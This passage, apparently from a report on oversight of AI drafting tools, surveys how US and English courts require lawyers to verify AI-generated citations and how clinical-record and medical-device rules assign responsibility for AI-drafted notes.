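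This example is the clearest support in the US guidance for letting a tested tool do part of the work. A lawyer who tests 50 contracts and finds no errors has reason to trust the tool, but not to assume that the next thousand summaries are all sound. A tool that makes a serious error in 6% of summaries still has about a 5% chance of producing 50 in a row without one (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Because the example concerns a review of documents for a client, it offers much less support for filing unread authorities in court.

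Some courts have considered more specific rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires verification that the authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". Vaquill notes that the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI but rejected it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm it had sanctioned.

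A drafting tool can help lawyers show how they checked a brief. In *Farris*, the court ordered the lawyer to explain how he had checked each brief and to provide a copy of every authority from Westlaw or Lexis. A log of each lookup, with the text it retrieved and the name of the lawyer who read it, would provide much of what such an order requires, whereas a log that showed only a green tick would not.

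### The duty in England

The English High Court said in *Ayinde* that lawyers who use AI for research must check its accuracy "by reference to authoritative sources" before they rely on it to advise a client or address a court. The court listed the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers. Lawyers who use research that someone else did with AI have the same duty.

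This wording seems to leave more room for automation than the New York rulings do. If a program looks up a case in the National Archives' database and shows the lawyer the result, the lawyer has consulted an authoritative source, just as if they had typed in the name themselves. The court did not rule on this, and the reasoning applies only to checking that a case exists and that its details and quoted words are correct. Someone who has read the case must still judge whether it supports the lawyer's argument.

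An LLM judge that works from memory would not meet the standard at all. The tribunal in *Zzaman* had suggested that users could reduce the risk by asking an AI tool not to answer when unsure and to point out weaknesses in their case. The High Court disagreed that this would materially reduce the risk, and said the critical safeguard was to check the output against an authoritative source. An LLM judge that reads the retrieved opinion comes closer to the standard, but its conclusion is still a model's interpretation of that opinion.

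The English court also expects stronger responses than some American judges have given. It said a public reprimand alone would rarely be enough, and that courts would probably refer lawyers who cite false cases to their regulators. It concluded that guidance alone had not worked, and that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make sure their lawyers follow the rules.

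### The clinician's signature

Rules on clinical records make a named person responsible for them but give less detail about how that person should check them. The federal conditions for hospitals that treat Medicare patients require every entry in a record to be complete, dated, timed and "authenticated" by the person responsible for providing or evaluating the care. A discharge summary must cover the outcome of the stay, where the patient is going next and the arrangements for follow-up.

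A program can confirm that a summary has all three parts and block filing if the signature is missing, but only a clinician who accepts responsibility for the entry can authenticate it. Judges require lawyers to read each case, but the rule doesn't require clinicians to compare each sentence with the conversation or the record. An employer that wants this comparison has to require it and allow time for it.

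### Device and AI rules

Whether regulators examine the software itself depends mostly on what its maker intends it to do. US law excludes software for purely administrative tasks from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It also excludes some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, if they can "independently review the basis" for those recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. A tool that only turns a conversation into a note is therefore easier to keep outside device regulation than one that adds a diagnosis or proposes a dose.

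A maker can meet that condition by showing the clinician the reasons and sources for a recommendation, whether or not the clinician reads them. Chanda and colleagues' experiment suggests that such sources can make a wrong answer more persuasive, so a tool that meets the condition could still mislead its users.

The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation also defines a medical device by its intended purpose. Software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis or treatment is a medical device, even if it runs on an ordinary computer. A note-writing tool could come under the regulation if the manufacturer added a feature that suggested treatment, even if the rest of the software stayed the same.

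The EU is phasing in separate duties under its AI Act for uses that the Act classes as high-risk. These uses include systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. That entry does not cover a tool that drafts motions for a private law firm, even if both use the same model and case-law database. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, disregard their output and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on them too much. A lawyer or clinician who signs a document still has to review it.
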